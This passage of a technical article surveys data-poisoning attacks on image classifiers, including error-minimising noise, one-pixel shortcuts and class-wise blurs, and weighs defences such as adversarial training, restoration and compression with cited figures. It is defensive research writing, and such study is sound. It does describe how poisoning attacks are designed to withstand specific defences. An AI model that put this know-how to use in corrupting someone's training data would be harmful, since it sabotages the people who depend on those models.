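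A defender who doesn't know the attack should compare the worst result in each column, which rises from 17.39% at 2/255 to 29.77%, 45.55% and finally 70.56% at 8/255. The matched budget, 8/255, is rarely the best choice against a given attack, but it has the best worst case of the four, as the theorem would lead one to expect.

The sharp drops for robust and stable noise are deliberate. In *CUDA*, Sadasivan, Soltanolkotabi and Feizi (2023) explain that the designers of robust noise search for noise that keeps the training loss low even after an adversary with a smaller budget, here 4/255, has increased it as much as possible. The noise can therefore withstand adversarial training at 4/255, which reached a clean accuracy of only 48.16% in their comparison. Adversarial training at 8/255 reached 78.71% on the same data.

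Liu and colleagues extended the range of defender's budgets to twice the attacker's. On images with their linear-classifier noise, clean accuracy was 78.15% at a defender's budget of 2/255, 83.36% at 4/255, 79.25% at 8/255 and 58.23% at 16/255. The same training at 16/255 on untouched images reaches only 60.15%, so nearly all the loss at that budget comes from the defence rather than the attack.

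### Choosing the distance

The two budgets must also use the same distance, because a radius means little unless the defender says how it is measured. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change one colour value by 127 steps out of 255, far more than an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows. But an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by 8 steps each, which produces an ℓ2 distance of 1.74 and so exceeds the ℓ2 budget.

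The MNIST-CIFAR dataset shows how much the choice of budget and distance matters. Each image combines a handwritten digit with a photo, and standard training produces networks that rely only on the digit. Tao and colleagues treat the dataset as the result of a delusive attack. In the clean data, each photo would come with a random digit, and the attacker has replaced that digit with one that reveals the class.

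Shah and colleagues, who created the dataset, had already tried adversarial training on it without success. They let the adversary change every value in the whole image by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Tao and colleagues used a different distance:

Δ(x, x′) = the largest change in the digit half, if the photo half is unchanged; otherwise infinite

With a budget of 1, the adversary can change the digit half to anything but cannot change the photo. Every image with a random digit then lies within the budget of the training image with the same photo, so the theorem applies. The table shows accuracy when the digits are random and only the photo identifies the class, where guessing would give 50%.

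| Network | Standard training | Adversarial, 0.3 everywhere | Adversarial, digit half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 49.1% | 51.6% | 91.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 48.9% | 49.2% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 48.8% | 49.2% | 90.8% |

After the successful training, VGG-16 scores 91.3% when the digits match the class, almost the same as with random digits, so it has evidently stopped using the digits.

The first ball probably failed because it weakened the photo half of the input instead of the digit half. Most pixels in a handwritten digit are nearly black or nearly white, so a change of 0.3 cannot turn a zero into a one. In photos, cats and horses start to become confusable at about 51/255, according to the matching results, and 0.3 is about 76/255. The adversary could seriously damage the photo while leaving the digit readable, so training favored reliance on the digit even more.

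Tao and colleagues could choose the right ball because they knew the shortcut was in the digits. A defender who let the adversary perturb the photo half but not the digits would have trained a model that classifies images by their digits.

### One pixel and a blur

Attackers can exploit a defender's choice of distance. In *One-Pixel Shortcut*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) changed a single pixel in each training image. For each class, they searched all 1,024 pixel positions in a CIFAR-10 image and eight extreme colours for the combination that differed most, and most consistently, from the images in that class. They then applied that colour at that position to every image in the class. The search takes about 30 seconds and needs no neural network.

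| Training of a ResNet-18 | Clean images | One pixel changed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.01% | 15.56% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 82.72% | 11.08% |
| Cutout | 94.77% | 61.68% |
| RandAugment | 94.91% | 71.18% |
| RandAugment and Cutout | 94.86% | 79.70% |

Adversarial training does not help at all against the white-pixel attack. An adversary limited to 8 intensity levels can darken a white pixel only from 255 to 247, which leaves it just as easy to recognise. The same adversary can substantially damage the image's other features, which makes the pixel relatively more useful for classification. To cover this attack, an ℓ∞ defender would need a budget of 255/255, which would allow the adversary to turn any image into any other.

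Cutout blanks out a random square of each training image, which sometimes removes the pixel. RandAugment applies random distortions such as shifts and rotations. Wu and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that adversarial training weakens shortcuts spread over the whole image, while Cutout weakens local ones. Error-minimising noise, which covers the whole image, shows the opposite pattern, with 83.02% under adversarial training and 25.83% under Cutout.

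Sadasivan and colleagues tested another kind of change, blurring each training image with a small random filter chosen for its class. Blurring by itself did little harm, since a ResNet-18 trained on images that all had the same blur reached 90.47% accuracy on clean test images. With a different blur for each class, accuracy fell to 18.48% because the network had learned to recognise the filters. It classified 99.91% of test images correctly when they were blurred with their own class's filter, but only 2.53% when they were blurred with another class's filter.

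Blurring changes colour values most along edges, often by much more than 8/255. Adversarial training recovered some accuracy, but less as the ℓ∞ budget grew, with 44.40% accuracy at 4/255, 32.85% at 8/255 and 19.32% at 16/255. ℓ2 budgets of 0.5 and 0.75 both gave about 51%. When the clean image is very far away under the chosen distance, enlarging the ball mostly destroys useful features before the ball reaches that image.

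Sadasivan and colleagues also tried a defence designed for the blur, in which the adversary searched for the most harmful deblurring filter for each class instead of the most harmful noise. Accuracy reached at most 46.21%. The idea fits the theorem, but the exact inverse of a small blur usually spreads across the whole image. Their filters covered at most 7 by 7 pixels, so the search may never have reached the clean images. Kim and Sandoval-Segura had more success with a simpler method in *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024). They sharpened the images with random filters and removed some of their frequencies, and reported substantially higher accuracy than adversarial training on three datasets.

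### Robustness at test time

A defender may also want her model to resist attacks on test inputs, and the matched budget can be too small for that. If the attacker has used the whole budget ε, the clean image lies at the edge of the region the defender searches, so many of the images that a test-time adversary could make from it lie outside that region.

In their 2022 paper, Tao and colleagues call an attempt to exploit this gap a stability attack. They prove that doubling the defender's budget closes it. Let the attacker move a clean image x to x + p, and let a test-time adversary move it to x + δ, where neither p nor δ is longer than ε. The distance between these two points is the length of δ − p, which is at most 2ε. A search of radius 2ε around the training image therefore covers everything the test-time adversary can reach. Writing the radius after the semicolon, this gives

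R_adv(f, D; ε) ≤ R_adv(f, D̂; 2ε)

This holds for every distribution and every attack within the budget.

In the Gaussian model, Tao and colleagues found that when the attacker raises every mean by ε, the defender needs a budget of ε + η to discard the weak features. With a budget r, the weak features keep a weight of η + ε − r, so she uses all of them until r reaches ε + η. A budget of ε only cancels the attacker's increase and leaves her with the fragile classifier that is best for clean data. The table gives the results for ε = 0.02, η = 0.01 and 10,000 weak features.

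| Defender's budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 (ε) | 92.1% | 49.4% |
| 0.025 | 91.0% | 66.5% |
| 0.03 (ε + η) | 84.1% | 83.6% |
| 0.04 (2ε) | 84.1% | 83.6% |

The gap can be much larger. Tao and colleagues show that if σ is at most (1 − 2η)/3 and there are at least 3/η² weak features, the matched budget gives a robust accuracy below 1%, while the classifier that uses only the strong feature stays above 99%.

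The experiments on CIFAR-10 follow the same pattern. The attack is the hypocritical perturbation that raised clean accuracy in the earlier tests, with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training data | Defender's budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8/255 | 82.17% | 46.99% |
| Perturbed | 8/255 | 88.07% | 35.44% |
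| Perturbed | 14/255 | 80.00% | 48.63% |

Of the two training budgets compared, the larger restores robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy by 8 points. Robust accuracy ends slightly higher than the result on clean data, but the difference is modest given standard deviations of 0.9 and 0.6 points over three runs. Tao and colleagues searched budgets between ε and 2ε and found 14/255 best for ordinary adversarial training. For its variants TRADES and MART, the best budgets were 12/255 and 14/255, respectively. They recommend about 1.5 to 1.75 times the attacker's budget in practice.

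To check that the attack works by strengthening non-robust features, they compared a network trained on perturbed data with one trained on clean data, both at 8/255. They used each network to push images towards randomly chosen classes, labelled the images with those classes, and trained a new network on the result. Only non-robust features connected these images to their labels. The new network classified 56.77% of ordinary test images correctly when the features came from the network trained on perturbed data, and 27.46% when they came from the one trained on clean data. The non-robust features learned from the perturbed data were therefore far more predictive.

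Robust error-minimising noise was designed to reduce clean accuracy, but it also works as a stability attack. It lowered robust accuracy to 33.09% and took 1,350.5 minutes to generate. An improved version of the hypocritical noise lowered robust accuracy to 32.79% and took 35.8 minutes.

### When the attacker's budget is unknown

A defender cannot infer the attacker's budget from the damage. Zhu and colleagues made their mutual-information noise with budgets from 4/255 to 16/255, and standard training on CIFAR-10 ended with accuracy between 9.83% and 10.49% in every case. Because the attacker needs to keep the changes hard to see, the defender can assume a rough upper limit on the budget, usually 8/255. But her guarantee would fail if she relied on that convention and the attacker used 16/255.

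With a small set of trusted clean images, the defender could train at several budgets and keep the model with the highest accuracy on those images. If she has 1,000 of them, a measured accuracy near 85% is typically off by about 1.1 points, which is precise enough to detect the large drops in the ten-attack comparison. She can't use held-out perturbed images instead, because a model that relies on the attacker's pattern does well on them. If she also needs robustness at test time, she has to attack the trusted images before measuring accuracy, because clean accuracy alone would not reveal the harm from the hypocritical perturbation, which raises it. Testing several budgets takes more computing time, because each one requires a complete adversarial training run.

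Without trusted images, it is safer to guess a budget that is somewhat too high than one that is too low. In the experiments of Zhu and colleagues, each additional 2/255 lowered accuracy on clean data by a little over 2 points, whereas too small a budget sometimes lowered accuracy by more than 50. This advice has a limit, since accuracy on clean data fell by 20 points when Liu and colleagues raised the budget from 8/255 to 16/255.

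Not knowing which distance the attacker uses is a harder problem than not knowing the radius. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 would in principle contain both every ℓ∞ change of 8/255 and every change to a single pixel, but Bhagoji and colleagues could not get adversarial training to converge above an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, even with only two classes. Another option is to combine defences, which Wu and colleagues tested by training on images that carried both error-minimising noise and an altered pixel. Accuracy was 10.61% with adversarial training alone, 39.62% with RandAugment alone and 46.23% with both. The same combination reached 85.50% when trained on clean images.

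## What does the defence cost, and are there cheaper ones?

A defender who cannot tell whether her data contain a delusive attack has to use adversarial training even when they don't, and so loses accuracy. In the 2021 experiments by Tao and colleagues, a ResNet-18 trained on untouched CIFAR-10 images reached a clean accuracy of 94.62% with standard training and 85.18% with adversarial training at 8/255, a loss of 9.44 percentage points. FAT, the variant that stops its searches early, reached 87.43%, a loss of 7.19 points.

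### When the insurance pays

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compares this loss to an insurance premium, and the figures from Tao and colleagues show when it is worth paying. Let p be the probability that an attacker has perturbed the whole training set with adversarial noise computed image by image. Under this attack, clean accuracy is 15.70% with standard training and 84.18% with adversarial training. The expected accuracies are

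standard: 94.62·(1 − p) + 15.70·p

adversarial: 85.18·(1 − p) + 84.18·p

Adversarial training has the better expected accuracy when 68.48·p is greater than 9.44·(1 − p), which means p must be above 12.1%. With FAT, the threshold is 9.3%. For ordinary adversarial training, four of the other five attacks give similar thresholds, from 10.9% to 12.3%. The fifth, the image-by-image hypocritical attack, does less damage, so its threshold is higher, at 27.1%.

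This calculation gives every lost point of accuracy the same weight. A company that could tolerate 85% accuracy but not 16% might choose adversarial training even if an attack were much less likely. The calculation also assumes that the defender must choose before she learns anything. She could instead use standard training, measure the accuracy on trusted clean images, and switch to adversarial training only if the result is poor. As few as 100 images are enough to distinguish 16% accuracy from 95%.

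### Why robustness costs accuracy

Non-robust features predict the label, so a classifier that stops using them loses information. Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues for the view that this loss is inherent, not a result of poor training. In the Gaussian model, for example, dropping the 10,000 weak features lowers accuracy on clean data from 92.1% to 84.1%. More data would not prevent this drop, because the defender in that model already knows the distribution exactly.

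Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, call a trade-off fundamental if it remains with unlimited data and computing power. They found such trade-offs in linear regression, in classifying two normally distributed classes, and in a two-layer network with a random first layer. Regression is the easiest case to check by hand. The learner predicts a number y as θ·x, and the risk is the average squared error. The adversary may shift the inputs by ε on a root-mean-square average. Then

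adversarial risk = ( √(standard risk) + ε·|θ| )²

Suppose x has mean 0 and variance 1, and y equals x plus noise with variance 0.25. Without an adversary, the best θ is 1, which gives a standard risk of 0.25. With an adversary of ε = 0.5, the best θ is about 0.71, which lowers the adversarial risk from 1 to 0.87 but raises the standard risk to 0.33. The standard risk rises because a smaller θ makes the prediction less sensitive to every change in x, including those that carry information about y.

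The trade-off also depends on the distance. Mehrabi and colleagues noticed that it vanishes for the two normal classes when the adversary's budget uses the ℓ2 distance. The Gaussian model with equal variances shows why. An adversary who can move each input by a straight-line distance ε lowers the total w·x by ε‖w‖, so

robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ/‖w‖ − ε) / σ )

The weights that maximise w·μ/‖w‖ are best for every ε, including zero. With an ℓ∞ budget, the adversary instead lowers the total by ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values, which penalises a classifier for spreading its weight over many features.

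Evidence also suggests that much of the loss on real images comes from limited data and imperfect training. According to the matching results, some classifier is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust at 8/255 on the cats and dogs in the CIFAR-10 training set. Mehrabi and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that extra unlabelled data can reduce the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) describes adversarial training on CIFAR-10 with up to 50 million images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Using the generator's internal features as an extra training signal improved robustness without lowering clean accuracy. *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that improves both clean and robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 and a larger network.

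However, scale may not close the whole gap. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites experiments in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90%, partly because some of the attacked images also fooled people.

### The best robust networks

In July 2026, Bunzel compared 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with ordinary ones. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most robust model had an accuracy of 93.6% on clean data and 75.28% under AutoAttack. It is a very large network improved by *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that suppresses small variations in a trained network's features. MixedNUTS, a 2024 system, had the highest clean accuracy on the same list, about 95.2%. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist.

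Most robust models lose more clean accuracy than these. The table shows the average difference in clean accuracy between the robust models and standard models of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset | Budget | Average difference, in points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | −3.50 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | −7.59 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | −8.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | −17.47 |

About half of these comparisons use a related network because no standard accuracy was available for the exact design. If only exact matches are counted, the figures for CIFAR-10 are similar, but the difference on CIFAR-100 falls to 13.96 points.

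A defender who has only perturbed data probably cannot match the strongest models. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) note in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks* that some of those models trained on 20 to 100 million synthetic images, compared with 50,000 images in the original training set. If the defender trained an image generator on her perturbed data, it might copy the attacker's patterns into every new image. A generator trained on clean images of the same classes would avoid this, but someone would need to have them. MixedNUTS has a similar problem because it combines a robust classifier with an ordinary one, and an ordinary classifier trained on perturbed data would learn the attacker's patterns. The defender can still use a larger network, which gained Tao and colleagues between 3 and 4 points in 2022.

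### Computing time and weaker classes

Adversarial training also takes much longer than standard training, which passes each batch of images forward and backward through the network once per update. A search with seven gradient steps, as in the 2021 experiments, adds seven more passes, so each update takes about eight times as much computation, or about eleven times with ten steps.

Tao and colleagues also warn that adversarial training can widen the accuracy gap between groups, and suggest fairness-aware robust training as a remedy. The Gaussian model shows how the gap can grow. Suppose two classification tasks each have 10,000 weak features, but the strong feature has a mean of 1 in one task and only 0.5 in the other. Standard training reaches 92.1% accuracy on the easier task and 86.8% on the harder one. Adversarial training drops the weak features from both, which lowers accuracy to 84.1%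 and 69.1%. The gap grows from about 5 points to 15 because the harder task depended more on the weak features.

### Mixing in clean data

The simplest alternative is to add clean images. Zhang and colleagues found that a network trained on CIFAR-10 reached 20.50% accuracy on clean test images when every training image had error-minimising noise, and 92.51% when half were clean. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16%, so most of the recovery comes from those images.

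*Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (Huang, Styborski and colleagues, 2024) varies the share of perturbed images for eight attacks. The table gives the clean accuracy of a ResNet-18 after standard training, which is 93.86% with no perturbed images.

| Share of images perturbed | Clean part only | Clean and perturbed parts together |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 92.38% | 92.57% to 94.02% |
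| 40% | 91.74% | 91.16% to 92.72% |
| 60% | 87.84% | 89.89% to 90.94% |
| 80% | 77.36% | 85.70% to 88.11% |
| 100% | – | 10.39% to 32.53% |

When 80% of the images are perturbed, standard training loses only about 6 to 8 points of accuracy, less than the 9.44 points that adversarial training loses without any attack. Keeping the perturbed images also helps in this case, because adding them to the clean ones raises accuracy by at least 8 points over training on the clean ones alone. So if an attacker controls only part of the dataset, adversarial training is usually a poor choice. In the 2022 experiments, it reached only 76.94% accuracy when a fifth of the images were clean and the rest carried adversarial noise.

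Mixing has no guarantee against attacks designed to withstand it. The Bayes-error perturbations of Zhang and colleagues hold accuracy down to 69.68% even when half the images are clean. A defender can bring accuracy back to 91.16% by discarding the perturbed images, but only if she knows which images are clean.

### Repairing the images before training

A defender who has no clean images can try to remove the perturbations. JPEG compression rounds away fine detail, which often includes much of the perturbation, and converting to greyscale removes patterns that exist only in the colours. Image Shortcut Squeezing uses both. Restoration methods use a generative model. In diffusion purification, the defender adds random noise to mask the perturbation, and a diffusion model then removes the noise and reconstructs the image. The defender needs to process each image only once, before standard training.

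Another approach is to distort the images randomly during training. CutMix, for example, pastes a piece of one picture into another and mixes their labels accordingly. UEraser tries several strong distortions and trains on the one with the highest loss. This resembles adversarial training, but it searches over ordinary image changes instead of small changes to each colour value.

Zhu and colleagues tested these defences on the same perturbed versions of CIFAR-10 they used for adversarial training, again with a ResNet-18. AVA and LE are restoration methods based on diffusion models, and D-VAE uses an autoencoder.

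| Perturbation | Adversarial training, 8/255 | UEraser | Compression | AVA | D-VAE | LE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.10% | 93.28% | 82.71% | 89.15% | 93.29% | 92.32% |
| Error-minimising | 84.57% | 91.41% | 82.78% | 86.62% | 91.42% | 90.93% |
| Neural tangent | 84.22% | 93.39% | 80.84% | 85.13% | 89.21% | 87.31% |
| Autoregressive | 84.54% | 93.32% | 82.79% | 88.38% | 91.11% | 89.75% |
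| Robust | 85.99% | 69.63% | 82.59% | 86.28% | 86.38% | 90.14% |
| Stable | 85.99% | 70.53% | 81.86% | 87.30% | 88.55% | 88.25% |
| Game-theoretic | 84.37% | 85.39% | 83.10% | 86.63% | 90.58% | 84.83% |
| Transferable | 84.10% | 92.60% | 82.61% | 88.72% | 91.49% | 85.12% |
| Mutual-information | 70.56% | 67.14% | 81.35% | 86.18% | 84.86% | 84.30% |

All three restoration methods beat adversarial training in every row, with or without an attack. Their advantage is greatest against mutual-information noise, at about 14 to 16 points. D-VAE lowers accuracy on clean data by only 1.16 points from the 94.45% of standard training. Against mutual-information noise, it is therefore worth using if the probability of an attack is above 1.5%, compared with 13.4% for adversarial training.

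UEraser causes an equally small loss of accuracy on clean data, but it is unreliable. It recovers more than 91% accuracy on four of the perturbed datasets and only 67% to 71% on three others. Ordinary augmentation barely helps. With CutMix, Cutout or Mixup, which blends whole images, accuracy was at most 27.22% on all eight perturbed datasets.

Compression takes almost no computing time and gives steady results, but in this table it lowers accuracy on clean data more than adversarial training does. Part of that loss comes from compressing too heavily. When Zhu and colleagues raised the JPEG quality setting from 6 to 30, accuracy on unperturbed data rose from 78.52% to 88.17%. At quality 30, accuracy on seven of the perturbed datasets was between 81.50% and 88.41%, higher than with adversarial training for five of them.

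### Attackers who expect a cheaper defence

Most of these attacks were not designed to defeat compression or restoration. Huang, Styborski and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, including some whose changes exceed a small budget per colour value. They also tested self-supervised learning as a defence, in which the network learns without labels to produce similar features for differently cropped and recoloured versions of the same picture. The network therefore tends to ignore patterns that cropping or recolouring destroys. Their adversarial training used a budget of 4/255, half the usual attacker's budget.

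| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Standard | Adversarial, 4/255 | Self-supervised | CutMix | Greyscale and JPEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.86% | 89.57% | 90.55% | 95.78% | 82.40% |
| Error-minimising | 32.53% | 89.31% | 88.45% | 38.40% | 82.12% |
| Adversarial | 12.45% | 85.67% | 75.77% | 8.38% | 81.10% |
| One pixel | 27.24% | 20.10% | 87.79% | 85.27% | 72.14% |
| Contrastive | 93.59% | 88.43% | 73.08% | 93.77% | 82.21% |
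| A different blur per class | 21.89% | 48.58% | 66.58% | 24.04% | 21.94% |
| Imperfect restoration | 10.39% | 32.21% | 43.24% | 15.21% | 29.42% |

The contrastive attack targets self-supervised learning and has almost no effect on standard training. The researchers' own imperfect-restoration attack blurs each class with a different random filter, then applies a second filter fitted to undo the blur as well as possible. The pictures look sharper than with the blur alone, scoring 0.775 instead of 0.561 on a similarity measure where 1 means identical to the original. Each class still keeps a trace of its filters, and none of the defences raised accuracy above 43.24%.

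Compression almost completely fails against the blur, which affects larger structures that JPEG mostly preserves. It also failed against blur on photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, where it gave 71.58% accuracy on clean data and 67.52% on images with robust noise, but only 3.58% on blurred ones.

Attackers can also design perturbations to withstand restoration. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) presents perturbations that remain effective after diffusion purification, although the method assumes full access to the model it attacks. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) reports similar resistance in tests with up to 250 purification steps. Both methods aim to stop image generators from imitating a particular person or subject, so their results do not show how much accuracy a classifier would lose. Still,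 the results make it risky to assume that AVA, D-VAE and LE would keep their high accuracies against an attack designed to defeat them.

### Guarantees without adversarial training

None of these alternatives to adversarial training has a guarantee like the theorem of Tao and colleagues, but restoration could in principle have one. Suppose a restoration method returned every image to within r of its original. The restored distribution would then lie within r of D, and the theorem would apply to it with a defender's budget of r. If r were 2/255, the defender could train adversarially at 2/255, where the ResNet-18 of Zhu and colleagues reaches 91.95% on clean data instead of 85.10%. Such a limit is hard to prove, because a generator that redraws a picture can change some colour values by more than the attacker did, even if the result looks clean and trains a good classifier.

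Trusted clean images offer a more practical guarantee. Suppose the defender keeps 1,000 of them out of training and her network classifies 85% of them correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, its clean accuracy is at least 81.1% with 95% confidence. If she used the same images to choose the best of ten defences, the margin would grow from 3.9 to 5.1 points. This guarantee holds for any training method and any attack on the training data, with no assumption about budgets or distances, provided the trusted images are a random sample of the data the network will be used on. The theorem's guarantee for the adversarially trained ResNet-18 of 2022 was far weaker, at most 47% accuracy even with untouched training data.
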